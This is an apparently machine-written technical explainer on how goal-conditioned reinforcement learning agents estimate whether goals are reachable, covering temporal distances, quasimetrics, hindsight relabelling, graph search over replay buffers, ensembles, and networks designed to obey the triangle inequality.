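# Estimating whether a goal can be reached: temporal distances, quasimetrics and goal-conditioned values

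## What it means for a goal to be reachable

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, such as a maze or a simulated or real robot arm. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a goal, such as a position in the maze or a photograph of a tidy table, and has to reach a state that matches it. One trained agent can then pursue many goals. Some of the goals it receives will be impossible to reach. The photograph may show a cup that has since broken, or a room behind a door that has since been locked.

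An agent that could estimate how many steps away a goal is, and whether it can be reached at all, could turn down a request it can't fulfill or choose another subgoal before acting. Researchers have trained several kinds of models to make these estimates. How far to rely on them depends on a few distinctions that are easy to miss, and a world of four rooms can illustrate most of them.

### States, policies and values

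A state is a full description of the environment at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do in that state. Each action moves the environment to a next state, which may be partly random. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a goal-conditioned policy chooses them based on the current state and the goal. The resulting sequence of states is a trajectory.

The agent receives feedback as a number called the reward. When the task is to reach a goal, the reward is commonly 1 on arrival, which ends the episode, and 0 at every other step. The learning algorithm usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number a little below 1, once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there. A goal-conditioned value, V(s, g), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect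 from state s when its goal is g.

The idea goes back at least to *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993), which gave an algorithm for learning to reach goals that change over time. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) then showed that a single function trained over both states and goals could generalise to goals that were not in its training data.

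### Distance in steps

When each action has one certain outcome, the temporal distance from s to g, written d(s, g), is the number of steps on the shortest path from s to g. If no path exists, the distance is infinite.

In the one-way-door example, an agent moves among four rooms, A, B, C and D. It can walk between A and B in both directions. A one-way door leads from B into C, and the agent can't leave C once it enters. Another one-way door leads from D into A, and no door leads into D. The agent can also stay in any room for a step. The distances are as follows.

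| From \ To | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | ∞ |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | ∞ |
| C | ∞ | ∞ | 0 | ∞ |
| D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

A procedure from N'Guyen, Moulin-Frier and Droulez (2014), in *Decision making under uncertainty*, fills in such a table mechanically. Start with 0 on the diagonal and infinity everywhere else. Enter a 1 for each single move: A to B, B to A, B to C, D to A. Then go over the table again and again, replacing each entry with the length of the best route through some intermediate room whenever that is shorter. The first pass finds A to C and D to B, both 2. The second finds D to C, which is 3, and a third pass changes nothing. Five entries are still infinite. Infinity is the default in this procedure, and an entry keeps it until a path turns up. (A neural network has no such default, which will matter shortly.)

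The table has a structure that mathematicians call a quasimetric. A quasimetric is a function d that meets these conditions for all x, y and z:

- d(x, y) ≥ 0, and d(x, x) = 0. Many authors add that the distance is 0 only when x and y are the same.
- d(x, y) + d(y, z) ≥ d(x, z). This is the triangle inequality.

An ordinary metric, such as distance on a map, must also be symmetric, but a quasimetric need not be, and temporal distances often aren't. N'Guyen and colleagues give the example of stairs, which are usually harder to climb than to descend. The door from B to C is an extreme case, since the distance is 1 step from B to C and infinite from C to B.

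Why should shortest distances obey the triangle inequality? Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021), in *A space of goals*, give a short argument by contradiction. Suppose that going from x to y and then from y to z took fewer steps in total than d(x, z). Then the agent could go from x to z by way of y and beat the shortest path, which is absurd. A detour can tie with the best route but never improve on it. (The link also runs the other way, since every quasimetric is the optimal cost of reaching goals in some environment, as Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, proved.)

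Textbook definitions of a quasimetric usually allow only finite distances, so representing unreachable goals requires allowing infinity as a value. The quasimetric conditions still hold, and the triangle inequality can then be used to show that some goals are unreachable. In the table, the distance from B to A is 1 step and the distance from C to A is infinite. The distance from C to B must therefore also be infinite, because otherwise the agent could go from C to B and then to A.

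All of this holds for the best possible policy, but Wang and colleagues point out that the values of an arbitrary policy need not form a quasimetric. In the four rooms, suppose a half-trained agent walks from A to B when its goal is B, and from B to C when its goal is C, but stands still in A when its goal is C. Its distances are 1 from A to B, 1 from B to C, and infinity from A to C, which violates the triangle inequality. The agent never reaches C from A, even though the environment allows it in two steps. An estimate of distance must therefore specify a policy. When no policy is named, "temporal distance" means distance under the best policy.

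### Arriving at all, arriving on average, and discounted value

When actions can go wrong, one number is no longer enough to describe how reachable a goal is. Here are three measures of reachability for four imaginary goals, with γ = 0.99.

| Goal | Chance of ever arriving | Expected steps | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, after 20 steps | 1 | 20 | 0.818 |
| 90% chance after 10 steps, otherwise never | 0.9 | ∞ | 0.814 |
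| Certain, after 1,000 steps | 1 | 1,000 | 0.00004 |
| Never | 0 | ∞ | 0 |

Each column gives the same value to some goals that another column distinguishes. The chance of arriving is the same for a goal 20 steps away as for one 1,000 steps away. The expected number of steps is infinite for both the risky goal and the impossible one, because a 10% chance of never arriving makes the average infinite.

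Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, addressed this last problem for planning under uncertainty. They define a dead end as a state from which even the best policy has probability 0 of reaching the goal. If every policy risks reaching a dead end, as in their example of climbing Mount Everest, and dead ends have infinite cost, then every policy has infinite expected cost, and expected cost can't be used to compare them. For such cases they propose maximising the probability of reaching the goal and using cost only to break ties.

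They also consider giving dead ends a finite penalty P, but this can rank a state from which the goal is still possible as worse than a dead end. Suppose that a state has a single action, which costs ε(P + 1) and leads to the goal with a small probability ε and to a dead end otherwise. The expected cost is P + ε, slightly more than that of the dead end. They fix this by letting the agent give up, at a cost of P, wherever the expected cost of going on is P or greater. No state then ranks worse than a dead end, but dead ends get the same value as states from which the goal is possible at a very high expected cost.

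The discounted value needs no such patch, at least on paper. With a reward of 1 on arrival and an episode that ends there, it equals the average of γ to the power of the number of steps, and a run that never arrives contributes 0. An unreachable goal therefore has a value of exactly 0, as Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, prove. Where outcomes are certain, V = γ^d, and the distance is recoverable as the logarithm of V to base γ. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, take this as their definition of temporal distance. (The formula depends on the episode ending at the goal. Some methods let the agent stay there and go on collecting reward, and *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) accordingly separates the reading of a value as a distance from its reading as a scaled probability.)

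At γ = 0.99, a goal 10 steps away scores 0.904, one 100 steps away 0.366, one 500 steps away 0.0066, and one 1,000 steps away about 0.00004. An unreachable goal scores 0. No trained network is accurate to the fourth decimal place everywhere, so in practice its estimates can't distinguish a goal 1,000 steps away from an unreachable one.

If the network is off by 0.01, the value for the goal at 10 steps might fall from 0.904 to 0.894, which converts back to about 11 steps, a minor error. For the unreachable goal, the same error raises the value from 0 to 0.01, which converts back to about 458 steps, so the goal looks distant but reachable.

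A popular alternative gives a reward of −1 for each step until arrival. With discounting, the value becomes −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ), which levels off at −100 when γ = 0.99. The goal at 1,000 steps has a value of −99.996, and the unreachable one has a value of −100. This is the same curve, shifted and stretched, so distant and unreachable goals are just as hard to tell apart. Which version trains better seems to depend on the setting. Park and colleagues found that the −1 reward worked better in practice, while Yang and colleagues found that it did worse in their experiments.

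Raising γ keeps scores distinguishable over longer distances, though the scores of very distant goals are still hard to tell apart. With γ = 0.999, a goal 1,000 steps away scores 0.37. But the scores for goals 10 and 11 steps away differ by only 0.001, compared with 0.009 when γ = 0.99, so the network has to be more precise about nearby goals to steer the agent well.

The meaning of "reachable" also depends on the measure. Yang and colleagues note that in some of the literature, a goal counts as reachable if a policy gets there in bounded expected time or within a fixed number of steps, whereas their own theorem about zero values applies only to goals that no policy has any chance of reaching. The 90% goal in the table fails the expected-time test but is still well worth attempting. For spotting hopeless requests, "unreachable" should have the strict meaning of a probability of 0 under every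 policy, and deadlines are better handled separately.

### Closed-off, nonexistent and over-budget goals

A goal can be bad for several unrelated reasons. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) classifies these reasons for agents that propose their own subgoals. We use the same categories here, with plainer names.

A *closed-off* goal is a real state of the environment that the agent cannot reach from its current state. For an agent in C, rooms A and B are closed off, though it could reach both a moment earlier, when it stood in B. Zhao and colleagues built a small grid game in which the agent collects a sword and a shield and can never drop either, so each pickup closes off every state in which the agent lacks that item. The starting point can also close off goals. Yang and colleagues describe a world of two separate rooms where each episode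 begins in one room and every tile in the other is closed off for that episode.

A *nonexistent* goal matches no state the environment can be in, such as a picture of a fifth room or one with the agent in A and C at once. In the grid game, Zhao and colleagues mention a scene with no agent and a subtler one with lava on every side of the agent, which looks like a legitimate position but never occurs. Nonexistent goals tend to come from generative models used to generate subgoals. Unlike being closed off, being nonexistent doesn't depend on where the agent stands.

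An *over-budget* goal can be reached, but not in the number of steps allowed. For example, an agent in D needs three steps to reach C, so C is over budget if only two are allowed. *C-Learning* (2020) learns the probability of reaching a goal in at most h steps, for each h. When outcomes are random, an agent can compare these probabilities across values of h to trade speed against reliability. Wrongly judging an over-budget goal to be unreachable is less serious than making the same error about a nearby goal, because the agent would have failed anyway, but it is still a mistake if someone could have granted more time.

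A goal is *out of distribution* if it is unlike the goals in the training data. This is a property of the data, not the environment, and a goal of any kind described above can be in or out of distribution. If the training trajectories all start in A and many end in C, then A is among the most familiar goals, but an agent in C cannot reach it. A detector of unfamiliar goals would accept A anyway. If the training agent never went through the door, then C is an unfamiliar goal, and the detector would reject it even though it is one easy step from B. Even nonexistent goals can become familiar if an agent is deliberately trained on imagined ones.

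### Hindsight relabelling and the missing infinities

Most goal-reaching agents learn from data altered by hindsight relabelling. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method because agents rarely reach their goals early in training, and so rarely receive a reward. The paper gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. The algorithm therefore takes a stored trajectory, replaces the original goal with a state the agent reached, and trains on the relabelled data.

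The gain from relabelling can be large. In one test, the agent had to turn one row of n bits into another by flipping one bit at a time, with a reward of −1 at every step until the rows matched. A standard algorithm solved the task for rows of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it.

Hindsight relabelling is still used in offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of trajectories and cannot try things out. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), for example, uses it to supply the goals.

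In the four rooms, suppose the agent sets out for D, which it can't reach, and visits A, B, A, B, C. The usual version of the method, "future" relabelling, pairs each state with a later state from the same trajectory. This pairs A with B and C, B with A and C, and C only with itself. If we add trajectories that begin in D, relabelling will eventually supply every finite entry of the distance table, but it will never supply any of the five infinite entries, because every later state in a trajectory is one the agent reached.

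The training data then don't determine the network's output for the pair "from C, to A". Both rooms appear in the data many times, but only in pairs where the goal was reached, and the network has learned that A to C takes two steps. Nothing in the data contradicts an output of "two" for C to A as well. Zhao and colleagues make the general point that a learner trained with future states as goals gives unreliable outputs when a planner proposes a past state.

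Future relabelling leaves impossible pairs out of the training data. This matters because the standard learning rule, called a Bellman update, could find these infinite distances if those pairs were included. The rule sets the value of a state to γ times the value of the best next state, unless the agent has reached the goal. From C the only next state is C, so each update on the pair "from C, to A" multiplies the value by 0.99, and a wrong initial guess of 0.5 falls below 0.01 after about 390 updates. For the pair "from D, to C", the rule passes back the value of A, which came from B, and the estimate settles at 0.97. The rule can therefore distinguish an impossible goal from one the agent hasn't reached yet, which is not possible from a record of failures alone.

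There are several remedies, and the original method already includes one. Andrychowicz and colleagues always replay each trajectory with its original goal as well, so the failed trip to D stays in the data. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) also uses both kinds of goal, taking positive examples from relabelled goals and negative feedback from the goals the agent missed. Another remedy is to choose the substitute goals differently. *Hindsight Goal Ranking on Replay Buffer for Sparse Reward Environment* (2021) lists the standard options: the final state of the episode, a future state, any state of the same episode, or a random state from all those stored. The "episode" option can pair C with the earlier A, and the "random" option can pair any room with any other, including D if some trajectory started there.

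Nonexistent goals stay out of the data under all four options, since every substitute is a state that the agent visited at some time.

### Turning a distance into a yes or a no

To act on an estimated distance, a system usually has to decide whether to accept the goal. The simplest rule is to accept it if the estimate is at most some threshold T and reject it otherwise. With exact distances, any finite T of 3 or more classifies every goal correctly in the four rooms, because the longest finite distance there is 3. In a larger environment, the designer has to know or guess the length of the longest worthwhile trip.

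Judging a goal reachable when its learned distance is below a threshold can produce two kinds of error. A *false acceptance* judges an unreachable goal reachable, and a *false rejection* judges a reachable goal unreachable. Suppose a network estimates the distance from D to C as 3.4 steps (truly 3) and from C to A as 2.6 (truly infinite). A threshold of 3 gets both wrong. A threshold of 4 accepts both, so it wrongly accepts A as reachable from C, and a threshold of 2 rejects both, so it wrongly rejects C as reachable from D. No threshold gets both right, because the network gives the unreachable goal a shorter distance than the reachable one.

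Discounting makes that trade-off harder. Accepting distances up to T is the same as accepting values of at least γ^T. With γ = 0.99 and T = 50, the cut-off is 0.605, so a network would have to overestimate an unreachable goal's value, which is 0, by at least that much to accept it. But this cut-off also rejects every goal more than 50 steps away. Raising T to 500 allows goals up to 500 steps away but lowers the cut-off to 0.0066, so an overestimate of 0.01 is enough to accept an unreachable goal.

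The two errors also have different consequences. Zhao and colleagues observe that after a false acceptance, the agent may commit itself to a goal it will never reach. After a false rejection, it may pass over a sound option for a riskier one. How often each error occurs depends on the mix of goals as well as on the test. In one of their planning agents, about 8% of the subgoals the generator proposed were closed off or nonexistent. Suppose a test wrongly accepts 10% of such subgoals and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. Out of 1,000 subgoals, it would reject 72 of the 80 bad ones and 92 of the 920 good ones, so more than half of its rejections would be mistakes. These mistakes matter little to a planner that can generate another subgoal in a fraction of a second, but they matter more when a robot refuses a person's request for one particular thing.

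## Search on the Replay Buffer and its catch-all for distant goals

A network that estimates distances has to output some number even for a goal the agent can never reach. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) had to address this because it uses values as step counts. Its agent gets a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the goal, with no discounting, so the value of a state is minus its temporal distance from the goal. Goals 100 and 1,000 steps away have values of −100 and −1,000, which are easy to tell apart. But an agent that never reaches the goal keeps collecting −1 forever, so the true value of an unreachable goal is minus infinity, which an ordinary network can't output.

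Training such a network on an unreachable goal does not converge. In the one-way-door example, an agent in C whose goal is A can only stay in C, so each Bellman update lowers the value of that pair by 1, from −5 to −6, then to −7, and so on. Clipping the values to a fixed range stops the decrease, but Eysenbach and colleagues found clipped networks hard to train.

### A histogram whose last bin means "N or more"

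Search on the Replay Buffer has the network predict a histogram over step counts instead of a single number, a technique known as distributional reinforcement learning. The first bin holds the probability that the goal is 0 steps away, the second that it is 1 step away, and so on. The last bin is a catch-all for distances of N or more steps.

If the agent is at the goal, the update puts all the probability in the bin for 0. Otherwise it takes the next state's histogram and shifts it one bin to the right, because the goal is one step further from the current state than from the next one. Probability in the last bin stays there, and probability from the bin before it is added. With five bins, (p₀, p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄) becomes (0, p₀, p₁, p₂, p₃ + p₄).

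Suppose the network starts with a uniform histogram for the pair "from C, to A". The next state is always C, so each update shifts the pair's own histogram.

| Updates | 0 steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more | Average, counting the last bin as 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
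| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.0 |

After four updates all the probability is in the last bin, and it stays there. The discounted value in the previous section needed about 390 updates for this pair. Both take longer in practice, because a real network moves only part of the way towards its target with each update. For the pair "from D, to C", the same rule settles on the bin for 3 steps, so five bins are enough to distinguish every reachable room from every unreachable one.

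With four bins, the last bin would mean "3 or more", and the histogram for D to C would be identical to the one for C to A. Very distant goals and unreachable ones always share the last bin, and the number of bins alone determines how distant a goal must be to fall there. In the paper's experiments, the predictions ran from 0 up to the longest episode allowed in training, which was 20 steps for the agents that navigated houses. Such an agent would make the same prediction for a goal 25 steps away as for one behind a locked door.

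The rule also depends on what counts as the end of an episode. Eysenbach and colleagues mark an episode as finished only when the agent reaches its goal, not when time runs out or the agent gets stuck. If getting stuck also counted as finishing, an agent in B with A as its goal could stop the −1 rewards by stepping into C. This would take one step, the same as walking to A, so the dead end would look as good as the goal.

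The last bin gains probability only for state-goal pairs that come up in training. In the house experiments, 80% of training goals lay within four steps of the start, and the rest could be anywhere in the house. The agent trained on goals it had failed to reach as well as those supplied by hindsight relabelling. But an agent that moves north, south, east and west through a house can generally walk back the way it came, so it would have met few unreachable goals, if any.

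### Searching a graph of remembered observations

The learned policy was good at reaching only nearby goals, so the method breaks long trips into short ones. It takes 1,000 observations from the replay buffer, the store of the agent's past experience, and makes each one a node in a graph. It draws an edge from one node to another if the predicted distance is below a cut-off, MAXDIST, of 3 steps, and treats every other pair as infinitely far apart. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds a chain of waypoints from the agent's current state to the goal, and the policy heads for the first one.

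Like the hand-filled table for the four rooms, and unlike the network, the graph has infinity as its default.

In the previous section, a plain threshold of 3 misjudged two faulty estimates, 3.4 steps from D to C (truly 3) and 2.6 from C to A (truly infinite). Searching a graph with the same threshold as its edge cut-off corrects the first error. The cut-off removes the direct edge from D to C, but the search still finds the route because the edges from D to A, A to B and B to C are each one step long. The second error gets worse, because the false edge from C to A stays in the graph and makes B seem reachable from C as well, in 2.6 + 1 = 3.6 steps.

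Eysenbach and colleagues call such false short cuts "wormholes". They are especially dangerous in graph search because 1,000 observations make almost a million ordered pairs, many of which never came up in training. If the network badly underestimated the distance for one pair in 100,000, the graph would contain about ten wormholes. A shortest-path search is also likely to use them, because it favours the edges that look shortest.

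To guard against wormholes, Search on the Replay Buffer trains an ensemble of three networks with separate weights on the same data. All three should converge on the correct distance where the data determine it, and they are unlikely to make the same mistake elsewhere. Before searching, the algorithm combines their estimates by taking either the largest or the average, and the choice made little difference. If the networks estimate 2, 20 and 20 steps for C to A, the largest is 20 and the average is 14. Both are well above the cut-off, so the wormhole disappears. Keeping the weights separate mattered more. When the networks shared the layers that process images, their errors became highly correlated and the wormholes came back.

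Combining the estimates also discards information. If all three networks estimate 20 steps, they have probably learned that the goal is far away or out of reach. If they estimate 2, 20 and 20, training probably hasn't determined whether the goal is near or far. Taking the largest estimate gives 20 in both cases. The method uses the ensemble to get a better distance estimate but doesn't use the disagreement between the networks.

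### Results in mazes and houses

In two simple mazes, many goals took even the best policy more than 100 steps to reach. The learned policy reached only nearby goals on its own, but with search added it reached goals over 100 steps away with little drop in success.

A harder test used simulated 3D houses, where the agent saw its surroundings and its goal only as panoramic images. For each distance from 2 to 20 steps, Eysenbach and colleagues drew 30 pairs of start and goal positions and gave the agent 100 steps to get within a metre of the goal. Their method succeeded about 90% of the time even for the most distant goals, while the success rates of four earlier methods fell quickly with distance. They also trained an agent on 100 houses and tested it on 22 new ones, building a graph for each new house from 1,000 random observations. The agent reached almost 80% of goals 10 steps away and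 40% of goals 20 steps away. Without search, its success rate was below 20% at 10 steps and near zero at 20.

Taking the method apart showed which pieces mattered.

- Without the histogram, the agent did worse than one that moved at random.
- The ensemble raised success by 10 to 20% on goals at least 10 steps away. This fits its purpose, since a longer route has more chances to include a wormhole.
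- Cutting the graph from 1,000 observations to 100 made no discernible difference.
- MAXDIST needed careful tuning. If it was too small, the search found no path, and if it was too large, more underestimated distances got into the graph.

Eysenbach and colleagues also came close to testing the distances as a yes-or-no judgement. They compared their method with Semi-Parametric Topological Memory, the best of the earlier methods, which also searches a graph but learns its distances from the behaviour of a random policy. They measured how well each method's distances predicted which goals the policy would reach, across all possible thresholds. Search on the Replay Buffer scored 22% higher on the area under the precision-recall curve. This is good evidence that the distances track what the policy can do. It is much weaker evidence about impossible goals, because the navigation tests drew goals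 at known distances from the start, so every goal had a path to it.

### When the search finds no path

If the graph contains no path to the goal, the algorithm uses the ordinary policy to try to reach it. Suppose the three networks have correctly learned that A cannot be reached from C. The search finds no path, and the agent sets off for A anyway. The failed search is a warning, available before the agent moves, but the algorithm never uses it to reject the goal.

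*Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Opryshko, Quan and colleagues, 2025), a direct successor, suggests that refusing would often have been a mistake. It adds a similar graph search to agents that are already trained. It compares a hard cut-off, which deletes every edge longer than a threshold τ, with a soft penalty, which keeps long edges but greatly increases their weight. The table gives the results for an agent called HIQL on simulated mazes. In the "stitch" tasks, the training data contain only short trajectories, which the agent has to join up.

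| Task | Episodes with no path (hard cut-off) | Success (hard cut-off) | Success (soft penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant maze, stitch | 25% | 66% | 81% |
| Humanoid, giant maze, stitch | 84% | 14% | 78% |
| Ant, giant maze, stitch | 99% | 2% | 79% |
| Ant, large maze, random exploration | 0% | 53% | 27% |

In the giant ant maze, the search with the hard cut-off found no path in 99% of episodes, yet the agent with the soft penalty reached the goal in 79%. Most of those missing paths must therefore have been false rejections. An agent that refused every goal without a path would have refused nearly everything, including many goals it could have reached. (The last row goes the other way, but success there varied by more than 30 percentage points between training runs.)

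The soft penalty multiplies the length x of a long edge by 1000^(x/τ). With τ = 24, an edge of 24 steps has a weight of 24,000 and one of 48 steps has a weight of 48 million, so the search uses long edges only when there is no better path. This fixes false rejections, but it also gives every edge between two different nodes a finite weight. The search therefore always returns a path, which removes the warning that a failed search used to give.

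The distances themselves can't be infinite either. HIQL learns discounted values, and Opryshko and colleagues clip these slightly before converting them to steps. With γ = 0.99, their formula can't give a distance above about 1,146 steps, so this maximum is another catch-all for both more distant goals and unreachable ones.

They do offer a different warning, which is the length of the longest hop on the planned path divided by the estimated distance of the whole trip. A high ratio means the data contain few states between the start and the goal. For another agent, GCIQL, the ratio was 0.04 to 0.22 on maze tasks, where the search often helped, and 0.46 to 0.62 on robot-arm tasks, where it raised the success rate by at most 2 percentage points. But a low ratio doesn't guarantee that the search will help. On the giant humanoid maze the ratio was 0.11, and GCIQL succeeded 0.2% of the time with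 or without search, because its policy was unreliable even over short distances. The ratio also predicts only whether planning will help on a task, not whether a particular goal can be reached. When planning doesn't help, the agent again falls back on its ordinary policy.

Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, do use the absence of a path, though only to choose a route. In one of their mazes, teleporters send the agent to one of three exits at random, and one exit leads to a dead end. Their planner assigns an infinite distance where the graph has no path to the goal, and it avoids any edge that might lead the agent to such a place. The false shortcuts here come from lucky trajectories in the data, and an ensemble would probably not catch them because all its members would learn from those same trajectories.

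### LEAP's feasibility vector

*Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies* (Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues, 2019) introduced LEAP (Latent Embeddings for Abstracted Planning), a planner that handles unreachable goals differently from Search on the Replay Buffer. It uses a value function with a time limit. V(s, g, t) is minus the distance that will remain between the agent and goal g after the agent has tried to reach it for t steps from state s. A value of 0 means that the agent will arrive, and −3 means that it will end up 3 units short. An unreachable goal therefore has a finite value. But the value can't distinguish a goal that can never be reached from one that needs more than t steps, and a goal just behind a thin wall may score almost as well as one the agent can reach.

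To plan a long trip, LEAP picks a chain of subgoals and collects the value of each leg, from the start through the subgoals to the goal, in a list called the feasibility vector. Three subgoals make four legs, so the vector has four entries. The planner looks for subgoals that bring every entry as close to 0 as possible.

It scores a chain by its worst leg. Suppose one plan has entries (0, 0, −3, 0) and another has (−1, −1, −1, −1). The first has the smaller total shortfall, 3 against 4, but its third leg may well run into a wall, while no leg of the second falls short by more than 1. Nasiriany and colleagues found that scoring by the worst leg worked better than adding up the shortfalls, which makes sense because one impossible leg ruins the whole plan.

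The subgoals in *Search on the Replay Buffer* are observations the agent has made, so they all correspond to possible states. LEAP generates its own subgoals, and its value function is reliable only for goals that resemble the states it was trained on. When Nasiriany and colleagues let the planner search directly over the pixels of an image, it found pictures that had high values but corresponded to no possible state. These are false acceptances of nonexistent goals. The search finds them because it looks for the best score, which is also why a shortest-path search finds wormholes.

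LEAP addresses this with a second network, a variational autoencoder, which compresses images into a few numbers and can turn them back into images. The planner searches over those numbers, with a penalty for values that are improbable under the model. This penalty discourages nonexistent subgoals, while the feasibility vector is used to avoid unreachable ones. A heavier penalty produced subgoals that were more plausible but had worse values, so its weight needed tuning.

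The combination worked well on tasks that require a detour. In one, a simulated robot arm had to push a puck to a target and then move its hand somewhere else. LEAP brought the puck to within 10 cm of its target after 400,000 training steps, and the next best method needed five times as many. But LEAP has no rule for refusing a goal either. It carries out the best plan it can find, however bad the worst leg of that plan is. (Zhao and colleagues later tested a histogram-based evaluator on LEAP that screens out infeasible subgoals.)

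### Disagreement as a warning

Eysenbach and colleagues expected better measures of uncertainty to make their method less sensitive to MAXDIST. The obvious candidate is the disagreement among the members of their ensemble, which their method discarded. Ensembles are now common in goal-conditioned agents, but researchers still seem to use them mainly for other purposes, and figures on how often disagreement identifies an unreachable or out-of-distribution goal are hard to find.

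Two systems from October 2026 are typical. *World-Model Policy Arbiter for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) averages the values of three networks to decide which of several policies should act next. *VaDar* (2026) trains ten networks and combines their values, for example by taking the average or the minimum, to curb overestimation. Neither rejects a goal because its networks disagree. *DISCOVER* (2025) measures the disagreement among six networks, but uses it to help choose goals for the agent to practise on. It favours unfamiliar goals because the agent can learn from them.

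The closest evidence that ensemble disagreement can work as a veto comes from robots facing unfamiliar physics with their goals unchanged. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot in simulation while varying its weight by up to 1 kg either way. Their ensemble's disagreement on a small set of recordings from the real robot exceeded their threshold, so they held the policy back. After further training with variations of up to 3 kg, the disagreement fell below the threshold, and the robot completed every trial on three kinds of floor with a 3 kg load attached.

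However, they modified the usual ensemble by training its members to give poor predictions on deliberately altered simulations, so that the members would disagree there. When they tested four other ensemble methods on a simulated robot whose mass they changed, two failed to separate familiar conditions from unfamiliar ones, and the other two separated them only at some stages of training. *SEVI* (2026) also gives reason to doubt plain ensembles. It studies a network that predicts whether a robot's action will break a safety constraint. On the task of plugging in a USB connector, the network's uncertainty estimates beat an ensemble's on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Using the predicted risk and the uncertainty together gave the best results. The equivalent for goals would be to keep the estimated distance and the disagreement as separate signals.

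Another option is to train a detector of unfamiliar states directly. The data contain only familiar states, so *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (2025) generates artificial states away from the data and trains a classifier to tell them from the real ones. Such a classifier could reject many nonexistent goals, but it would still accept familiar goals that the agent cannot reach, such as room A for an agent in room C.

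## Networks built to obey the triangle inequality

An ensemble catches a wormhole only when its members disagree about it. Another safeguard is to limit which sets of distances a single network can output. Suppose a network estimates 2.6 steps from C to A, 1 step from A to B, and 50 steps from C to B. These estimates violate the triangle inequality, but an ordinary network can still output them. Since about 2020, researchers have designed networks whose outputs obey the triangle inequality whatever the training data.

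### What a symmetric distance cannot express

The standard way to satisfy the triangle inequality was to have a network turn each state into a vector (a list of numbers) and use the straight-line distance between two vectors as the estimate of the distance between their states. Straight-line distance obeys the inequality, but it is the same in both directions. In the one-way-door example, C can be reached from B in one step, but B can't be reached from C. Wherever training places the two rooms, the estimate for at least one direction will be badly wrong.

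Kobanda and Radji (2026), in *Intrinsic-Energy Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Induce Quasimetric Spaces*, prove this in general. They consider any score E(x, y), which they call an energy, that is finite exactly when y can be reached from x. If E is also symmetric, then whenever y can be reached from x, E(x, y) and E(y, x) are both finite, so x can also be reached from y. A symmetric energy of this kind therefore can't represent a one-way door.

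A network that outputs a finite number for every pair never meets their first condition, but the same argument works with a threshold. A symmetric distance between B and C is at most T in both directions or in neither, so a system that accepts goals within T steps must either falsely accept B from C or falsely reject C from B. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, make a similar point about planners that measure distances between encoded images, and their own planner uses one of the asymmetric designs described below.

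### An encoder and a head

In these designs, an encoder, which can be any network, turns each state into a vector, and a formula called the head turns two vectors into a distance. If the head obeys the triangle inequality for all vectors, the inequality holds whatever vectors the encoder produces, so training can change the encoder freely.

One simple head measures only the decrease in each coordinate. Going from 5 to 2 counts as 3, and going from 2 to 5 counts as 0. The decrease from x to z is never more than the decrease from x to y plus the decrease from y to z, so each coordinate obeys the triangle inequality. The maximum, sum and average of the decreases across coordinates obey it too.

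This head can already represent the four rooms if a large number, here 100, replaces infinity. Each room's vector lists its distances to A, B, C and D.

| Room | To A | To B | To C | To D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

From B to C, only the third coordinate decreases, from 1 to 0, so the distance is 1. From C to B, the first coordinate falls by 99 and the second by 100, so the distance is 100. The distances for the other pairs are also correct, with 100 in place of every infinity.

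Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use a version of this construction to prove that their network can approximate any continuous quasimetric on a compact space as closely as desired. The proof covers only finite distances, and it shows only that suitable vectors exist, whereas a real encoder has to learn them without seeing the table.

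### Deep Norms, Wide Norms and Metric Residual Networks

Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *An Inductive Bias for Distances*, introduced two heads that work on the difference between the two vectors. A Deep Norm passes this difference through several layers and outputs its "length". The design ensures two properties:

- Doubling the input doubles the output. The layers have no constant terms, which would break this.
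- The output for the midpoint of two inputs is at most the average of their outputs. The weights that connect one layer to the next must be non-negative to ensure this, so the training code resets any negative ones to zero after each update.

The triangle inequality follows. If p is the difference between the vectors for x and y, and q is the difference between those for y and z, then p + q is the difference between those for x and z. The output for p + q is twice the output for the midpoint of p and q, and this is at most the output for p plus the output for q.

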